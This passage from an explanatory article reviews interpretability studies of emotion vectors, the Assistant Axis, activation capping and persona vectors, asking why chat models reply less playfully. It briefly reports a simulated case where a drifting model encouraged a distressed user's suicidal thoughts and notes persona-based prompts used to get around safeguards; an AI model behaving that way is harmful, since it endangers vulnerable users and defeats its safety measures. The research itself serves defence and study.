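Sofroniew and colleagues caution against treating the readings as moods, despite labels such as "brooding". They interpret the vectors as evidence that the model represents emotion concepts and that these affect its behaviour, and they leave open whether a language model could feel anything. The same vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters, so a high reading for "sad" may only mean that someone in the text is sad. The readings also follow whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state attached to one speaker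 and found no convincing evidence of one, though they can't rule it out.

There is also no evidence that the model is hiding playfulness when it gives a flat reply. The researchers found vectors for emotions that a speaker has reason to feel but doesn't show, and the one for anger became active when users insulted Claude and it answered calmly. But steering with these vectors made speakers deny an emotion, so they seem to represent evasion more than a hidden feeling. The vectors for positive emotions were also much harder to interpret.

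### Whether an excited user gets a calmer reply

Part of the same study is relevant to how a model responds to a user's excitement. Psychologists call the intensity of an emotion "arousal", whether the emotion is pleasant or not. Enthusiasm and outrage are high in arousal, and nostalgia is low.

Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI, each with a randomly assigned emotion. From these they computed one set of vectors for the emotion of whoever is speaking and another for the emotion of the other party. The two sets pointed in almost unrelated directions, but some vectors in one set resembled vectors for different emotions in the other. For example, the vector for the other party being angry resembled the vectors for the speaker being sorry and guilty.

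For each emotion in the other speaker, the researchers then averaged the arousal of the current speaker's emotions, giving more weight to those whose vectors were more similar to that emotion's. High arousal in one speaker went with lower arousal in the other (r = −0.47). The pleasantness of the emotions showed no such relationship (r = 0.07).

This pattern may dampen replies to excited users, though the study did not test this. If it does, someone who arrives with a joke and several exclamation marks would tend to get a more measured answer and might find it deflating. One transcript in the study fits this idea. The "calm" vector is inactive while a user gushes about talking to an AI but active during Claude's reply, and the "happy" vector is active in both.

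Other results point the other way. The vector for "the other speaker is happy" most resembled those for being astonished, disgusted, horrified, surprised, shocked and amused, none of which is calm. When the researchers steered with it, Claude answered a plain greeting with two emoji and said it was "thrilled to have the opportunity to assist with any tasks and projects". The reply is excited, but like the jolly reply about the ficus without its pun, it offers help instead of conversation.

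A correlation of −0.47 leaves more than three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The researchers add that the pattern is a relationship between vectors, not a measurement of replies. The pattern could come partly from the dialogues, because the model that wrote them may have been better at writing pairs of emotions that were natural for it, such as an angry customer and a calm assistant.

Attempts to repeat the work on other models give further reason for caution about arousal. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B. The model's emotion vectors again differed most in how pleasant or unpleasant the emotions were. They matched human ratings of arousal about as well as Claude's had (r = 0.67), but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included,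 so Hollowell does not count the arousal result as replicated.

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. Their match with human arousal ratings peaked at 0.45 and 0.41 when Gemma had written the stories, but at no more than 0.21 when Apertus had. Pleasantness came through clearly with both sets. The relationship between speakers in Claude rests on arousal scores from a language model, which agreed well with human ratings (r = 0.90), so these results don't undermine it directly. Neither replication tested it, though.

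Even if the dampening is real, it can't explain the speech tips. Gerald's owner was deadpan about the landscaping firm and the ficus, so there was little excitement to calm. The reply about a room without windows is also low in arousal, yet it keeps the campaign going.

### The Assistant Axis

Emotion vectors measure one concept at a time, but Lu and colleagues measured how close a model's whole persona was to its default assistant, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 275 roles, including an editor, a jester and a ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Under each prompt, the model answered 240 questions, such as what it thought of people who take credit for others' work. A judge model removed answers that didn't take on the role, and Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for that role.

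The model also answered the questions as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two averages, using only roles that the model had fully adopted:

axis = m(default) − m(roles)

An activation's position on the axis is how far it extends in this direction. Lu and colleagues found almost the same direction when they looked for the main way the roles differed. Along that direction, the default assistant was only 3% of the range from one end. On the next nine main differences, it was at least 27% from either end.

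Consultants, reviewers and analysts are near the assistant's end, and bards, tricksters and ghosts are far away. Comic personas mostly seem to be far away too. "Fool" was among the roles least like the default in Gemma and Llama, as was "comedian" in Qwen, and "goofy", "flippant" and "irreverent" were among the traits least like Qwen's default. The return to default seen in long conversations may correspond to a movement inside the network back toward the assistant's end, which would be a large shift for a comic persona. Gerald's campaign manager might be an exception, because a campaign manager is a kind of consultant, and a deadpan one could be funny while staying quite close to the assistant.

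Steering along the axis also affects base models. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, used it to steer the base versions towards the assistant, and had them complete sentences such as "I would describe myself as". Both models' completions described friendlier, more helpful characters. Gemma's characters were also less often energetic or outgoing, and Llama's were less often creative or curious. Helpful characters in the text the models were first trained on may have been less lively. If so, training a model to be a helpful assistant could make it less playful even if no judge preferred dull replies.

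### Movement during a conversation

Lu and colleagues then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

The four subjects did not include playful conversation, so the nearest evidence comes from about 15,000 individual user messages. Practical questions and requests for a checklist kept the models close to the assistant end, but requests for a particular writer's voice, such as a "rougher, more ironic" one, moved them away. A joke that invites the model to play a character might move them away too, but this is a guess.

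The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user has just written, although that message depends on the conversation so far. This would help explain a sudden change like the one in Gerald's third turn. If the network processed the message about the ficus as a request for campaign advice, the model could move close to the assistant end at once.

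Ding and colleagues found that long coding sessions made models less guarded, whereas the coding conversations here were stable. Both results could be correct because Ding and colleagues scored the wording of replies rather than activations.

### Holding a model near the assistant

Drift can be dangerous. In one of the simulated conversations, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Lu and colleagues therefore tested activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant end. It changes an activation h as follows:

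h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula adds 3v to an activation at position 2, bringing it up to 5, and leaves an activation at position 7 unchanged. The researchers applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with τ set so that a quarter of the positions they had recorded fell below it.

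Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around a model's safeguards. It did not lower overall performance on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings improved the scores slightly. None of those tests measures humour or harmless role-play, the abilities capping is most likely to weaken.

In steering experiments, researchers moved models away from the assistant end, and the models took on assigned roles more completely. Qwen, told to be a debugger, normally gave its own name, but when steered it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, it said it prayed to the god of the code. Moving models towards the assistant end had the opposite effect. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, recommended boycotts where it had previously suggested sabotage.

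That change is desirable when the model is playing an extremist. In a harmless game, though, it could make a model playing a campaign manager with a grudge against a ficus drop the character and offer tips on public speaking. No one has reported testing this, and the experiments used open models, so they don't show that anything like capping makes ChatGPT or Claude sound flat.

### Persona vectors for humour

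Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, come closer to measuring humour itself. To find one, researchers give a model pairs of instructions, one asking for a trait and the other for its opposite, and compare the average activations. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) uses this approach for seven traits, including "humorous", in three models with at most eight billion parameters. Each trait had five pairs of instructions and 20 questions.

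A simple classifier could identify from the activations whether the model had received the instruction for a trait or for its opposite, with about 89% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is an average over all seven traits and three models, so humour alone could be easier or harder to detect. It also shows only that an instruction to be humorous is detectable in the activations, not that the model's replies are funny.

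The experiment compared generated replies in detail only for sycophancy, hallucination, optimism and apathy, not for humour. Its results still matter for steering a model towards jokes, because they show that a steered model's text can change without the supposedly important part of the steering being responsible. The intervention combined several operations, and the one that was supposed to produce the effect was a filter fitted to the trait. Removing only the filter changed the wording of 285 out of 480 replies but made no consistent difference to how strongly they showed the trait.

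A proper test for playfulness would need a similar control. Researchers could add either the "playful" vector or a random vector of the same length to the model just before its reply about the ficus, then have readers score tone and engagement without knowing which vector was used. If the "playful" vector restored only the exclamation marks, it would represent tone. If the model also found a way to beat the ficus, the fall in the "playful" reading after post-training would start to look like a cause of the behavior users complain about.
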